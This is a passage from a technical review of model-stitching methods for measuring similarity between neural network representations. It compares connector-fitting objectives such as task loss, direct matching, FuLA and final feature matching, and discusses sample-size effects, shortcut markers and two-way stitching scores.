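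These correlations are weaker evidence about the choice of objective than the paper's conclusion might suggest, because Balogh and Jelasity did not include task-loss matching in either test. Its correlation with probing accuracy would probably depend on the direction of stitching. When the receiver is cut at the last ResNet block, relative accuracy rises steadily from 0.40 to 1.00 as the source layer gets deeper. If probing accuracy also rises with depth, the correlation would be high. When the last block is the source, relative accuracy is 1.00 for every receiver, so the correlation is undefined.

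The comparison also favours functional direct matching over the geometric indices, because direct matching's score and the standard it has to predict are both classifier accuracies. Both fall when class information disappears, whereas CKA and Procrustes distance don't use the labels. A high correlation between them therefore shows that direct matching tracks how much class information is available, which is only part of what people mean by similarity.

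### Is the same layer the right answer?

Athanasiadis and colleagues point out that functional similarity has no ground truth. The architecture determines which layers share a position, but it is only a reasonable guess that those layers do the same work.

The guess is weakest for neighbouring blocks, because the skip connections may make a block's output almost the same as the previous block's. Choosing block 4 instead of block 3 may be a small mistake or no mistake, but the pass rates count it the same as choosing block 8. The average distance between the chosen and correct layers would be more informative, particularly for the transformers, where every measure has a low pass rate.

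Retrained copies can also behave differently. Ding and colleagues compared 100 BERT models that differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. On sentence pairs designed to defeat a common shortcut, accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The distances between the models' representations correlated with these differences, with a Spearman's $\rho$ of 0.46 for CKA, 0.55 for Procrustes distance and 0.57 for projection-weighted CCA. A measure designed to ignore all variation between seeds would therefore miss real differences in behaviour.

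The check within a network has a firmer basis, since nothing can be more similar to a layer than the layer itself. But only a measure of similarity has to meet this requirement, and stitching accuracy measures whether the receiver can do its task with what the source provides. A late layer contains the class information in an accessible form, so a value of 1.00 may be correct. Interpreting it as a degree of resemblance would be a mistake. Athanasiadis and colleagues also found that the asymmetry persists when they fit connectors without labels or output probabilities, so some of it does not depend on the task loss.

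### When unusual activations still work

Whether out-of-distribution activations count as incompatibility depends on the claim being made. Someone assembling a hybrid network wants correct outputs and may not care what the activations look like. Out-of-distribution activations are a more serious problem for the claim that two networks process images in the same way.

*Model Alignment Search* (2025) explains why. A connector only needs to produce a small set of activations sufficient for each behaviour, and can ignore the natural variation in the target representation. For example, a receiver normally gets different activations for a running dog and a sleeping one, but a connector could send both to the same point without losing accuracy. The connector can also use directions in the source that have no effect on the source network's own behaviour. A connector's success therefore does not show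 that the two networks solve the task in the same way.

The receiver learned to respond to its usual activations, so its responses to very different ones may be less reliable when the images change. Balogh and Jelasity measured accuracy only on the ordinary test images. Testing the same hybrids on blurred or noisy photographs would show whether stitches that produce out-of-distribution activations lose accuracy sooner than those that produce normal ones.

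Normal-looking activations do not guarantee a match either. Mai and colleagues found that direct matching could reduce the average distance at the cut to around 0.001 without making the final features similar. Balogh and Jelasity found that direct matching on ImageNet also gave surprisingly low similarities among the later layers within a single network, especially in the transformers. They suggest that a network too small to handle a thousand classes well may develop brittle representations that are hard to match.

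Balogh and Jelasity still consider task-loss matching suitable for showing a lack of functional similarity. If the receiver gets the answers wrong even when the connector can produce any activations its family allows, a connector that also had to stay close to the target would be unlikely to do better. The relative accuracy of 0.40 from block 1 into block 8 is evidence of such a lack. This evidence depends on the connector being trained well, however, since a stitch can also fail because of poor optimisation, as Mai and colleagues found at early cuts.

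## Fitting the connector to the receiver's later layers

Task-loss matching scores a connector only by the hybrid's answers, so the trained connector may produce activations that the receiver never normally gets. Direct matching compares activations only at the cut, where an error can be small and still ruin the answers. Several newer objectives instead compare the hybrid with the receiver's original network at the layers between the cut and the output.

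### Functional Latent Alignment

Athanasiadis and colleagues proposed Functional Latent Alignment (FuLA) in 2025. It borrows from feature distillation, in which a small network learns to reproduce the internal activations of a larger one. FuLA trains only the connector. Each image goes through both the hybrid and the receiver's original network, and training reduces the difference between their activations at the cut and at later layers, up to the penultimate one.

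Let $g$ have $k$ layers, with the cut after layer $j$. Write $g_{j \to l}$ for the receiver's layers $j+1$ to $l$, so that $g_{j \to j}$ leaves its input unchanged. FuLA minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{l=j}^{k-1} C_l \, \frac{\lVert g_{j \to l}(T(f_{\le i}(x))) - g_{\le l}(x) \rVert_F}{\lVert g_{\le l}(x) \rVert_F}\right].$$

Each fraction is the relative error at one layer. Dividing by the size of the original activations prevents layers with large values from dominating the sum. The weights $C_l$ are non-negative, add up to 1, and are equal by default.

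The objective uses no labels. It also leaves out the output layer, to keep the connector from exploiting irregularities in the classifier's decision boundary. (The 2025 formula includes the output layer, although the accompanying text excludes it. In *Grounding Functional Similarity*, Athanasiadis and colleagues stop the sum at the penultimate layer.)

In practice, FuLA compares activations only at the places where the networks are also cut. A ResNet-18 has nine such places, one after the first convolution and one after each of the eight residual blocks. The loss for a connector after the first convolution therefore has nine terms, each with a weight of 1/9. For a connector after the last block, only one term remains, and FuLA becomes direct matching with normalised errors.

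### Errors that vanish and errors that grow

Suppose the target activation is (2, −2). The receiver's next layer applies a ReLU to both coordinates, which gives (2, 0). The penultimate layer has a single neuron that computes $w = \text{ReLU}(3u - 4)$, where $u$ is the first coordinate, so $w = 2$. The classifier gives the correct class a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-w})$. The three connector outputs in the table are each at distance 1 from the target.

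| Connector's output | Relative error at the cut | After the ReLU | At the penultimate layer | FuLA loss | Task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| (1, −2) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| (3, −2) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.78 | 0.01 |

Direct matching scores all three equally. The error in (2, −1) disappears at the ReLU, while the error in (3, −2) triples by the penultimate layer. Task loss is still lowest for (3, −2), because overshooting increases the network's confidence in the correct answer. FuLA ranks (3, −2) last, but it still assigns a loss of 0.12 to the harmless error in (2, −1), because one of its terms compares activations at the cut.

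For a small error $e$ at the cut, the error at layer $l$ is approximately $eJ_l$, where $J_l$ contains the derivatives of that layer's activations with respect to the connector's output. Each FuLA term therefore gives more weight to directions that the receiver amplifies. Soft-label matching has a similar effect, but it gives no weight to directions that leave the output probabilities unchanged. FuLA still gives weight to such a direction if it changes a later layer's activations.

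In real networks, too, errors of the same size can have different effects. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) added random perturbations to the outputs of feed-forward layers in several language models. The size of a perturbation was generally only weakly correlated with its effect on the loss, while a gradient-weighted distance predicted changes in the output well. A connector's errors are not random, so the correlation may differ in stitching.

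Guijt, Thierens and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data*, developed another intermediate objective for combining networks that outline organs in medical scans. They place connectors at many cuts and pass every image through the network twice. One copy keeps its original activations, while the other may have gone through earlier connectors. The loss compares the two copies at later cuts, so it reflects each connector's downstream effects and all the connectors can train at once.

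The experiment compared direct matching with the new method on two networks trained on pelvic scans from different hospitals. With direct matching, performance fell significantly as hybrids used more connectors. With the new method, most hybrids stayed close to the original networks' performance. The two methods performed about equally when a hybrid used only a few connectors. Ordinary stitching tests use only one, so this result gives little reason to expect a gain there. However, the two networks had very similar architectures and may have been unusually easy to join.

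### Robust accuracy from two non-robust networks

The objectives differed more clearly in a test with adversarial examples. Athanasiadis and colleagues trained ordinary ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, which had about 94% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack. They also trained robust versions on an equal mix of clean and adversarial images, where the attack could change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. These networks had about 85% accuracy on clean images and 41% under attack.

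They then fitted connectors on clean images, adversarial images or a mix of both, and generated the attacks against the hybrid itself. With every objective, connectors fitted on clean images gave hybrids whose accuracy moved gradually from the receiver's level to the source's as the cut moved deeper.

When the fitting data included adversarial images, stitching two non-robust networks with a connector fitted by task loss or soft labels produced a hybrid with robust accuracy that neither network had, but the hybrid lost accuracy on clean images. The effect was stronger when all the fitting images were adversarial. Hybrids made by direct matching or FuLA still interpolated between the two networks, and had robust accuracy above zero only when at least one network was robust. The same pattern held for ResNet-34 and for a ResNet-18 without skip connections.

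Since both half-networks were frozen, the new robustness must have come mainly from fitting the connector. A non-robust network may contain features that survive an attack, and a connector trained on attacked images could learn to pass on only those. Such features would be a real property of the source, but the stitched network's robustness would not be evidence that the two networks work alike, because the receiver's original network has no robust accuracy to reproduce.

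The problem may be specific to some architectures. In *Grounding Functional Similarity*, Athanasiadis and colleagues repeated the test with connectors fitted and evaluated on only one kind of image. Soft-label matching was again erratic when the receiver was a non-robust convolutional network, but on ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, it was stable and generally gave higher similarity than FuLA.

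In the 2025 experiments, FuLA usually produced more accurate hybrids than direct matching. The main exception was a non-robust source joined to a robust receiver using only adversarial images, where direct matching did better at the deeper cuts. Athanasiadis and colleagues suggest that FuLA reveals a mismatch in the later layers that direct matching does not. To support this, they fitted FuLA connectors with all the weight on the penultimate layer. Similarity there declined from the sixth cut onwards for this pair but stayed fairly steady for the others.

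That explanation is plausible, but it makes FuLA hard to criticise, because a higher score than direct matching counts as finding alignment that direct matching missed, and a lower score counts as finding a mismatch that direct matching missed. Both methods gave chance-level accuracy at the last cut for this pair, but this agreement is not independent confirmation because their objectives are almost the same there.

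### Late layers still fit into early ones

Balogh and Jelasity blamed task-loss matching for the high scores between distant layers. If they were right, an objective without labels should remove the pattern in which late layers can feed early ones but not the reverse. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested this by using FuLA to join every pair of the nine cuts in their ResNets, and the pattern remained.

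They also began with direct matching and added up to three terms from later layers, and the pattern emerged gradually as they added deeper terms. Direct matching itself showed some asymmetry when they fitted it on the full training set. Within a single network, joining the fifth cut to the third gave higher accuracy than joining the third to the fifth. Direct matching departed from the pattern only when a late source fed a much earlier receiver.

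Researchers have concluded that stitching is directional because of how the networks process information. This is plausible because a late layer has already extracted the class, while an early layer leaves computation that the connector must replace, which an affine map usually cannot do.

FuLA uses no labels, but it still depends partly on the task. A trained classifier has largely separated the classes by its penultimate layer, so matching that layer's activations gives the connector much of the same information as matching the output probabilities. Some of the asymmetry that appears when the loss includes deeper layers may therefore still come from the receiver's task. The asymmetry under direct matching is better evidence of a real property, although it is also measured by classification accuracy.

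The result answers only part of Balogh and Jelasity's objection. It is strong evidence that the one-way pattern does not require task loss, but not that a one-way score measures resemblance. Athanasiadis and colleagues suggest averaging the scores from the two directions, which accurately identified corresponding layers when they stitched a network to itself. For the ResNet-18 scores in the previous section, the average would be 0.70 for blocks 1 and 8, and 1.00 for either block with itself.

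They also see useful detail in the one-way scores. Skipping the first five layers of a CIFAR-10 network gave 59% accuracy, while using the penultimate features of a network trained on different images gave 60%. They describe the two cases as functionally equivalent. But one hybrid lacks several processing steps and the other uses features learned for another task, so the two hybrids may make quite different mistakes.

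### Matching only the final features

Mai and colleagues moved the comparison to the end of the receiver. For a receiver with $N$ layers, cut after layer $n$, their final feature matching minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert g_{n \to N}(T(f_{\le n}(x))) - g_{\le N}(x) \rVert_2^2\right].$$

Here $g_{\le N}(x)$ denotes the features the original model produces before any task-specific classifier. The method resembles FuLA with all the weight on the last feature layer, except that it squares the errors and does not normalise them.

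They introduced it after measuring errors in hybrids with SigLIP2 as source and DINOv2 as receiver. Direct matching made the error at the cut very small, but the difference between the final features was much larger, especially after early cuts. They suggest that the frozen layers accumulate and amplify small mismatches. For example, an error that grew by 20% at every layer would grow 55-fold over 22 layers but only 1.4-fold over two.

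Final feature matching greatly reduced the final difference at early cuts, while the error at the cut stayed about as small as with direct matching. Connectors with almost the same error at the cut can therefore have very different effects later.

The table shows percentage accuracy on satellite images for stitching in the reverse direction, from DINOv2 to SigLIP2, with perceptron connectors. In the first two results columns, only a linear classifier on top of the hybrid was trained on labels. SigLIP2 alone, with the same kind of classifier, reached 53.5%.

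| Cut after layer | Direct matching | Final feature matching | Final feature matching, then task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.4 | 51.4 | 51.7 |
| 6 | 48.2 | 53.1 | 59.8 |
| 10 | 51.0 | 56.1 | 61.1 |
| 14 | 48.5 | 51.0 | 68.0 |
| 18 | 45.3 | 55.7 | 72.0 |
| 22 | 48.2 | 54.7 | 71.8 |

(The lower two-stage figures for layers 6 and 10 in an earlier section, 55.8 and 59.3, come from other tables in the same paper.)

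Final feature matching beats direct matching at every cut, but the sizes of the gains do not fit the explanation that errors grow as they pass through frozen layers. By that explanation, the gain should be largest at layer 2, where errors pass through the most frozen layers. The gain there is 2.0 points, the smallest in the table, while the largest is 10.4 points at layer 18. Errors may grow mostly in directions that the classifier does not use, or they may grow differently when stitching in this direction.

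Three of the hybrids also beat SigLIP2, even though the connector was trained only to reproduce SigLIP2's features. A perfect copy would match SigLIP2's 53.5%, so any real advantage must come from imperfect copying, perhaps because the features retain useful details from DINOv2. Some of these small differences could also be due to chance.

### Two-stage training

Mai and colleagues recommend using final feature matching first and then training the connector on the labels. At layer 2, this reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 25.1% for task loss alone.

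Training on the labels added only 0.3 points at layer 2, so almost all the success there came from the stage without labels. From layer 14 onwards, training on the labels added 16 to 17 points. In the opposite direction, from SigLIP2 to DINOv2, it added 7.4 points at layer 2 and over 20 from layer 14 onwards.

Final feature matching passes gradients through the same 22 frozen layers as task loss and still produces a good connector, which is further evidence that the long path is not the only problem at early cuts. However, it provides much more guidance than task loss, since a label identifies one of 62 classes, while the final features contain 576 tokens with 1,024 numbers each, or about 590,000 targets per image.

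### When a failed fit is evidence of incompatibility

At layer 2, two-stage training with the same type of connector reduces the penalty relative to SigLIP2 from 28.4 points to 1.8. The fitting procedure therefore caused at least 26.6 points of the original penalty.

This weakens Balogh and Jelasity's view that task-loss matching remains suitable for showing a lack of functional similarity. How much it weakens a particular result depends on the cut. Their relative accuracy of 0.40 from block 1 into block 8 of a ResNet-18 is fairly safe from this objection, because after block 8 the network only averages over positions and applies a linear classifier, so an affine connector there has no poor local minima. A failure at an early cut, followed by many nonlinear layers, is much weaker evidence of dissimilarity.

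Training can even fail to find a connector that is known to exist. In *Grounding Functional Similarity*, Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched ViT-Base, a larger vision transformer, to itself at corresponding layers, where the identity map is a correct connector. Soft-label matching failed to recover it, although training started from a least-squares solution that should already have been close. They counted this as a failed sanity check.

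Self-stitching can therefore help estimate how much accuracy a fitting procedure loses by itself. Mai and colleagues joined DINOv3, a newer relative of DINOv2, to SigLIP2 after layer 6 and got 45.0% accuracy, 8.5 points below SigLIP2 alone. Inserting a connector into SigLIP2 itself at that layer lowered its accuracy by 3.0 points. The other 5.5 points could reflect a real incompatibility, but a connector between two different models is probably also harder to find than one close to the identity.

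Two-stage training does not remove this uncertainty, as shown by the linear connector from DINOv2 to SigLIP2, which scores 26.1% at layer 2. A failure is more convincing if it recurs across several objectives and starting points, particularly if the same procedures succeed on a pair with a known connector.

### Choosing an objective without ground truth

Without ground truth, researchers judge these objectives by whether their results look reasonable. Athanasiadis and colleagues expect a good hybrid's properties to fall between those of its two networks, so they treat robust accuracy that neither network had as a warning sign. Mai and colleagues welcome hybrids that outperform both originals, and take any gain over their self-stitching baselines to mean that the hybrid has successfully combined the models' strengths.

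The 2025 paper presents FuLA as a more reliable measure overall. In the later *Grounding Functional Similarity*, Athanasiadis and colleagues find that no objective is clearly best, and report that FuLA and direct matching can also exploit misleading cues in the fitting data.

Researchers can create partial ground truth by rotating a layer's activations and building the inverse rotation into the next layer. The modified network computes the same function as the original, and a good fitting method should recover the rotation. This would test whether a method can find an exact match, but separately trained networks usually don't have one.

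For those networks, the choice of objective partly defines similarity. In the earlier example, (2, −1) and (2, −2) produce the same activations at every later layer. They are different under direct matching but equivalent under final feature matching, however accurately the connector is fitted.

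## How much data the connector sees, and which data

Every fitting objective averages an error over a set of inputs, so the connector also depends on which inputs the researcher chose and how many. The number of inputs varies widely, and Balogh and Jelasity fitted their direct-matching connectors on only 100 images for every dataset, including ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. A connector can fit coincidences when there are too few images, or patterns that hold only for those images when the selection is too narrow.

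### How much noise a connector can fit

Suppose a target neuron has nothing to do with the source, so that its values on $n$ rows are independent random numbers. Least squares on $p$ source neurons will still match part of them. The columns that the connector can produce form a $p$-dimensional subspace of the $n$-dimensional space of all columns, and least squares projects the target column onto it. On average, a random column has a share $p/n$ of its squared length in any such subspace, so the expected explained variance is

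$$\mathbb{E}[R^2_{\text{fit}}] = \min(p/n,\; 1).$$

With three rows and two source neurons, least squares explains two thirds of pure noise on average. Once $p$ reaches $n$, it explains everything.

Treating every position in an image as a row helps a lot in early layers and much less in late ones. The table shows the formula's results for 100 CIFAR-10 images in a ResNet-18.

| Stage | Grid | Source channels ($p$) | Rows from 100 images ($n$) | Noise explained ($p/n$) |
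|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32×32 | 64 | 102,400 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 16×16 | 128 | 25,600 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 8×8 | 256 | 6,400 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 4×4 | 512 | 1,600 | 0.32 |

From one stage to the next, the number of positions falls by a factor of four and the number of channels doubles, so the ratio of channels to positions grows eightfold.

The 0.32 figure assumes that the target's values are independent from row to row, but in real networks, positions in the same image tend to have similar activations. If all 16 positions were identical in both networks, 100 images would supply only 100 different rows, and 512 channels could fit any target. So the true figure for the last stage is probably above 0.32, unless many of the channels are redundant.

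Balogh and Jelasity's CIFAR-10 transformers have 65 tokens per image and 192 numbers per token, so 100 images give 6,500 rows and a ratio of only 0.03. But only 100 of those rows are class tokens, which are all the classifier uses after the last block. At that cut, 64 of every 65 rows used to fit a direct-matching connector are tokens that cannot affect the prediction. This may be one reason direct matching, when judged by accuracy, did little better than guessing at finding corresponding layers in these transformers.

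### Scores on the fitting images and on new ones

Let $\rho$ be the share of the target's variance that the best affine map would explain with unlimited data. If the rows are independent and the source's activations are roughly Gaussian, the expected scores are approximately

$$R^2_{\text{fit}} \approx \rho + (1-\rho)\frac{p}{n}, \qquad R^2_{\text{new}} \approx \rho - (1-\rho)\frac{p}{n-p-1}.$$

The coincidences that raise the score on the fitting images cause random errors on new ones. For the last stage of ResNet-18, with a true value of $\rho = 0.80$, the formulas give these scores.

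| Fitting images | Rows | Score on the fitting images | Score on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 800 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 1,600 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 500 | 8,000 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 50,000 (full training set) | 800,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

For the same pair of layers, a connector fit on 50 images could score 0.93 on those images and 0.44 on new ones. If the target were pure noise, a connector fit on 100 images would score 0.32 on those images and −0.47 on new ones, so only the score on new images would show that there was no relationship to find.

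Balogh and Jelasity computed their scores on the CIFAR-10 test set, so using too few images to fit the connector would have made their direct-matching scores too low.

### Why orthogonal maps need less data

If the two representations differ by a rotation plus noise and rows are plentiful, an orthogonal map has about half the estimation error of an affine one, in line with having about half as many free parameters. The advantage grows when rows are scarce, because some source directions can look almost constant in a small sample. Least squares may then give those directions huge weights, which an orthogonal map cannot do.

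When the source and target are large, unrelated tables of independent Gaussian numbers, random matrix theory gives the explained variance. These are the values for 512 channels.

| Rows | Least squares, fitted | Least squares, new | Orthogonal with scale, fitted | Orthogonal with scale, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0.32 | −0.47 | 0.22 | −0.22 |
| 600 | 0.85 | −5.9 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

At 600 rows, the least-squares connector is much worse than one that always outputs the target's mean, while the orthogonal connector does only moderate damage. Maiorca and colleagues found that orthogonal maps beat linear ones in a similar setting, with about as many anchors as dimensions.

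Comparing connector families on a small sample favours the strict ones and can make two networks look more like rotated copies of each other than they are. If the true relation between the networks includes unequal stretching, more flexible connectors eventually do better as the amount of data grows.

### Experiments that vary the sample size

Few studies vary the sample size directly. Maiorca and colleagues call the number of anchors an essential parameter and plot its effect on CIFAR-100 accuracy for each of their map types.

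Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, fitted affine maps from one language model's final hidden states to another's, then generated text with the second model's output layer. For one pair, Olmo-3-7B and Llama-3-8B, they varied the fitting set from 100 to 6,000 samples. Test loss fell rapidly up to 1,000 samples and levelled off at about 0.86–0.87. Training loss rose from about 1.41 at 1,000 samples to 1.54 at 6,000. They interpreted the rise as overfitting and chose 4,000 samples as their standard.

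The rise more likely means the opposite. As the sample grows, a map can fit fewer coincidences, so its training error climbs towards its true level. Overfitting would have shown up as a worsening test loss, and there was none. (It is also odd that training loss was higher than test loss throughout, so the two curves may not measure quite the same thing.)

A text supplies many rows, one per token. In another experiment by Gorbett and Jana, 4,000 exam questions gave about 1.55 million matched pairs of tokens, and the source had 3,584 numbers per token, so $p/n$ was about 0.002. This low ratio makes one of their claims hard to accept. They write that maps between the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B fit the training pairs to machine precision and still gave 0% accuracy. With far more rows than inputs, a map could fit that closely only if the relation between the layers were exactly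 linear. The tiny error they report is probably a measure of how accurately the software solved the least-squares equations.

Neither study tests how the necessary sample size changes with the cut. The ResNet-18 figures suggest that it changes a lot.

### Was direct matching handicapped?

In 2025, Athanasiadis and colleagues objected that few images and fixed batch-normalisation statistics had handicapped direct matching in an uneven comparison. Balogh and Jelasity had trained task-loss matching on the full CIFAR-10 training set, 500 times as many images as they used for direct matching. When Athanasiadis and colleagues removed both handicaps at once, by continuing from a 100-image solution with gradient descent, direct matching improved.

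The objection is convincing, but the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. According to the formulas, extra images should help most in the last stage of a ResNet-18 and hardly at all in the first, where 100 images already give 1,600 rows per channel. An improvement at early cuts would therefore suggest that the batch statistics were the cause. Updating those statistics cannot remove the random errors from a small sample.

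The new fit also used gradient descent instead of an exact solution, which was unnecessary. Least squares needs only the sums $A^\top A$ and $A^\top B$, which a program can add up batch by batch. One pass over the full training set then gives the exact solution. Repeating the calculation with 100, 500 and 5,000 images would isolate the effect of sample size.

In *Grounding Functional Similarity*, Athanasiadis and colleagues trained connectors with every objective on the full training set, starting from a least-squares fit on 500 images. Even with this much data, direct matching generally gave the lowest similarity, so part of the gap between it and the other objectives comes from the objective itself.

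Fitting a connector on few images does less harm when the fit is only a starting point. *Stitchable Neural Networks* (2023), which assembles networks of adjustable size from pretrained ones, also initialises its connectors on 100 ImageNet images by default, but then trains them, along with the pretrained weights, on the full dataset. Balogh and Jelasity's direct matching used the 100-image fit as the final connector.

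### Fitting on some of the classes

A large sample can still leave out part of the task. In the experiment with subsets of CIFAR-10 classes, Athanasiadis and colleagues added classes in label order, starting with airplanes alone, and tested each hybrid on all ten classes.

If the fitting set contains only airplanes, the connector can minimize task loss trivially by setting its matrix to zero and using the bias to send the receiver one fixed activation that it classifies as an airplane. The loss is then almost zero, and the hybrid classifies every image as an airplane. This solution does not work for direct matching because the connector must also reproduce how activations differ from one airplane image to another.

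But direct matching on airplane images can't determine the connector's weights for source directions in which airplanes never vary. Suppose a source neuron responds to fur and stays at zero for every airplane. Each gradient step changes the weights leaving a source neuron in proportion to its activation, so this neuron's weights keep their starting values, apart from any weight decay. On a photograph of a cat, the connector then uses these unfitted weights.

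The results fit this account. Every objective did poorly when the fitting set had few classes. Task-loss and soft-label matching overfitted most when the source network came from a different task (ten ImageNet classes). Functional Latent Alignment (FuLA) did best in that setting, keeping high similarity across all ten classes after seeing only some of them. When both networks had trained on CIFAR-10, FuLA was clearly ahead only when the fitting set had one class.

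Missing classes may also explain why Balogh and Jelasity found surprisingly low similarities when they used direct matching between later layers on ImageNet. The 100 images they used for fitting could include at most 100 of the 1,000 classes. Later layers respond most specifically to class, so missing classes would affect a connector there most. Refitting on a few images of every class would test this.

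### Markers that neither network had seen

The images used to fit a connector can also contain too much information. Athanasiadis and colleagues added a 4×4-pixel marker to each CIFAR-10 image used for fitting. In one version, the marker's colour depended on the class and its location was random. In another, the marker contained random noise and its location depended on the class. A third version combined the two cues. Both networks had trained on unmarked images, so only the connector could have learned to use the markers.

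Task-loss and soft-label matching exploited the markers, and their hybrids lost accuracy on clean images. Direct matching and FuLA kept their clean accuracy better, but both used the location markers when deep layers of an ImageNet source fed a CIFAR-10 receiver. Neither used them between two networks trained separately on CIFAR-10.

A connector trained without labels can still rely on a cue to the label, because the target representation already separates the classes and anything that predicts the class also predicts part of the target. Suppose a target neuron is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. One source neuron has the same value plus noise of variance 1, and another responds only to the marker, with 1 for the cat marker and −1 for the dog marker. The table gives the variance explained by the least-squares connector.

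| Fitting images | Tested on clean images | Tested on marked images | Tested with the two markers swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Marked | 0.00 | 1.00 | −3.00 |

When markers are present, least squares puts all the weight on the marker neuron and none on the noisy feature. If the source had predicted the target perfectly, including the differences between individual cats, the marker would have added nothing and received no weight. The problem is therefore worst when the networks have little in common, which is also when a false report of similarity does the most harm.

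In their later paper, Athanasiadis and colleagues measured the effect more directly by comparing how closely the hybrid agreed with the receiver's original network on marked test images and on images with the markers permuted across classes. If the connector ignored the markers, the difference would be about zero. With a source from a different task, there was a difference under every objective, and it was larger when each class's marker also had a fixed location. Replacing the coloured patterns with random noise removed the cue. Similar results on other convolutional networks and on transformers weaken the 2025 paper's argument that avoiding labels protects against shortcuts.

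Ordinary held-out images reveal a connector that has memorised noise, because the noise differs from image to image. They do not reveal one that relies on a marker present in both the fitting set and the test set, because the marker raises both scores. Detecting that reliance takes test images in which the marker is missing or points to the wrong class. Natural datasets contain weaker cues of this kind, such as the water around ships.

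### General images instead of task images

A connector that captures a stable relation between two networks should work on a task even when fitted on unrelated data. Mai and colleagues tested this by joining DINOv2 and SigLIP2 after layer 22 of 24. They trained connectors by final feature matching, using either images from the task or 1.1 million general images from the training data of LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. They then trained a linear classifier on each hybrid's features. The table gives accuracy in per cent on satellite images (fMoW) and animal species (iNaturalist).

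| Source and receiver | fMoW: task images | fMoW: general images | iNaturalist: task images | iNaturalist: general images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 into SigLIP2 | 54.7 | 53.8 | 77.3 | 77.45 |
| SigLIP2 into DINOv2 | 50.8 | 50.0 | 75.5 | 77.7 |

The general images did about as well. The fMoW differences are smaller than the standard error of about 1.2 points, and the only sizeable gap, on iNaturalist, favours the general images. Mai and colleagues conclude that stitching captures a basic alignment between the two models' representations rather than a narrow mapping for one task.

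The result is encouraging, but the test was lenient. The general set was about 77 times as large as the fMoW training set, so its size may have made up for its lower relevance. The new classifier could also adapt to any systematic errors in the connector's output. DINOv2's own features, with no connector, already gave 46.7% on fMoW, which makes a bad connector hard to detect. Stitching at layer 22 is also favourable because only two layers remain to amplify errors.

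Gorbett and Jana ran a stricter test on text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. They trained a linear classifier on one model's embeddings and froze it, then gave it another model's embeddings, translated by an affine map. They fitted the map on the task's own texts, on unrelated text from Wikipedia and film reviews, or on the unrelated text plus 128 examples from the task. The table gives the range of accuracies, in per cent, over the same three pairs of models.

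| Dataset | Task's own texts | Unrelated text | Unrelated text plus 128 task examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 91.6–92.4 | 71.4–85.9 | 88.2–89.2 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 98.6–98.9 | 53.5–79.6 | 94.1–96.5 |
| TREC (types of question) | 94.0–96.6 | 57.6–65.6 | 81.0–87.4 |

(Results on a fourth dataset, MNLI, were irregular. For one pair, the map fitted on unrelated text did better than the one fitted on the task.)

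The maps fitted on unrelated text do much better than guessing, so part of the relation between the models carries over. Gorbett and Jana describe the relation as largely task-independent, which is too strong given losses of 19 to 45 points on DBpedia and 31 to 37 on TREC. Unfamiliar subject matter cannot fully explain the losses on DBpedia, because its texts come from Wikipedia. A general corpus may contain too few examples of the distinctions a classifier uses, and using 128 examples from the task recovered most of the loss on all three datasets.

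## Two-way, task and invariance requirements on top of the connector

Researchers can make the similarity test stricter without changing the connector family by requiring more than a single good stitch on a single task. The simplest extra requirement is that stitching also works when the source and receiver are swapped.

### Taking the worse of two directions

Lenc and Vedaldi called two representations equivalent if some map takes one to the other, which requires a map in only one direction. By that definition, any layer is equivalent to the next one, because the network already maps the first to the second (although they also wanted the map to be simple). The reverse map may not exist. For example, a ReLU turns both −1 and −2 into 0, so no connector can recover the original value from the output.

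A good stitch from $f$ into $g$ therefore shows only that the activations of $f$ contain what the later layers of $g$ need for the task. Almudévar and Ortega fit a connector in each direction and keep the lower relative accuracy:

$$S(f, g) = \min\left(\frac{\text{acc}(g_{>j} \circ T_{fg} \circ f_{\le i})}{\text{acc}(g)},\; \frac{\text{acc}(f_{>i} \circ T_{gf} \circ g_{\le j})}{\text{acc}(f)}\right).$$

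For blocks 1 and 8 of Balogh and Jelasity's ResNet-18, the two-way score is 0.40, the lower of 0.40 and 1.00. Blocks 6 and 8 still score 0.97, which passes a threshold of 0.95.

Almudévar and Ortega measured the asymmetry by fitting connectors in both directions for their 12,459 pairs of layers. The differences in relative accuracy peak at zero, probably because neighbouring layers are nearly identical, but the distribution has heavy tails. They plot the distribution but do not report what share of pairs differ by a given amount. The pairs cover layers at all depths, so much of the asymmetry may come from late layers feeding early ones, which makes the result less informative about layers at the same depth.

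Taking the minimum also makes the score more vulnerable to poor optimisation, since one badly trained connector is enough to fail a pair. A pair can also pass without sharing all its information. For example, the two representations from an earlier section, which each matched a coin flip 90% of the time with independent errors, would get a perfect two-way score.

The two connectors are fitted separately, so sending activations to the other network and back may not return the originals. *Model Alignment Search* is stricter because it gives each network one invertible map, a rotation with a scale, into shared coordinates. To test a pair, it maps activations from both networks into these coordinates, replaces some of one network's values with the other's, maps the result back and checks whether the output changes as expected. The same maps work in both directions, so comparing ten networks takes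 ten maps instead of 90 connectors.

### Asymmetry as a measure of quality

Bansal and colleagues see the asymmetry as an advantage because it can show which of two representations is better, whereas a symmetric index such as CKA can only show that they differ.

They also found on CIFAR-10 that layers from later in training improved the same network at an earlier stage. Early layers from a wide ResNet-18 improved a narrower one, but not the reverse. CKA between the narrowest and widest networks, which differed eightfold in width, was 0.7 to 0.9, but it did not show which was better. Taking the minimum of the two stitching directions would also hide the improvement, so a paper that uses this minimum should report both directions as well.

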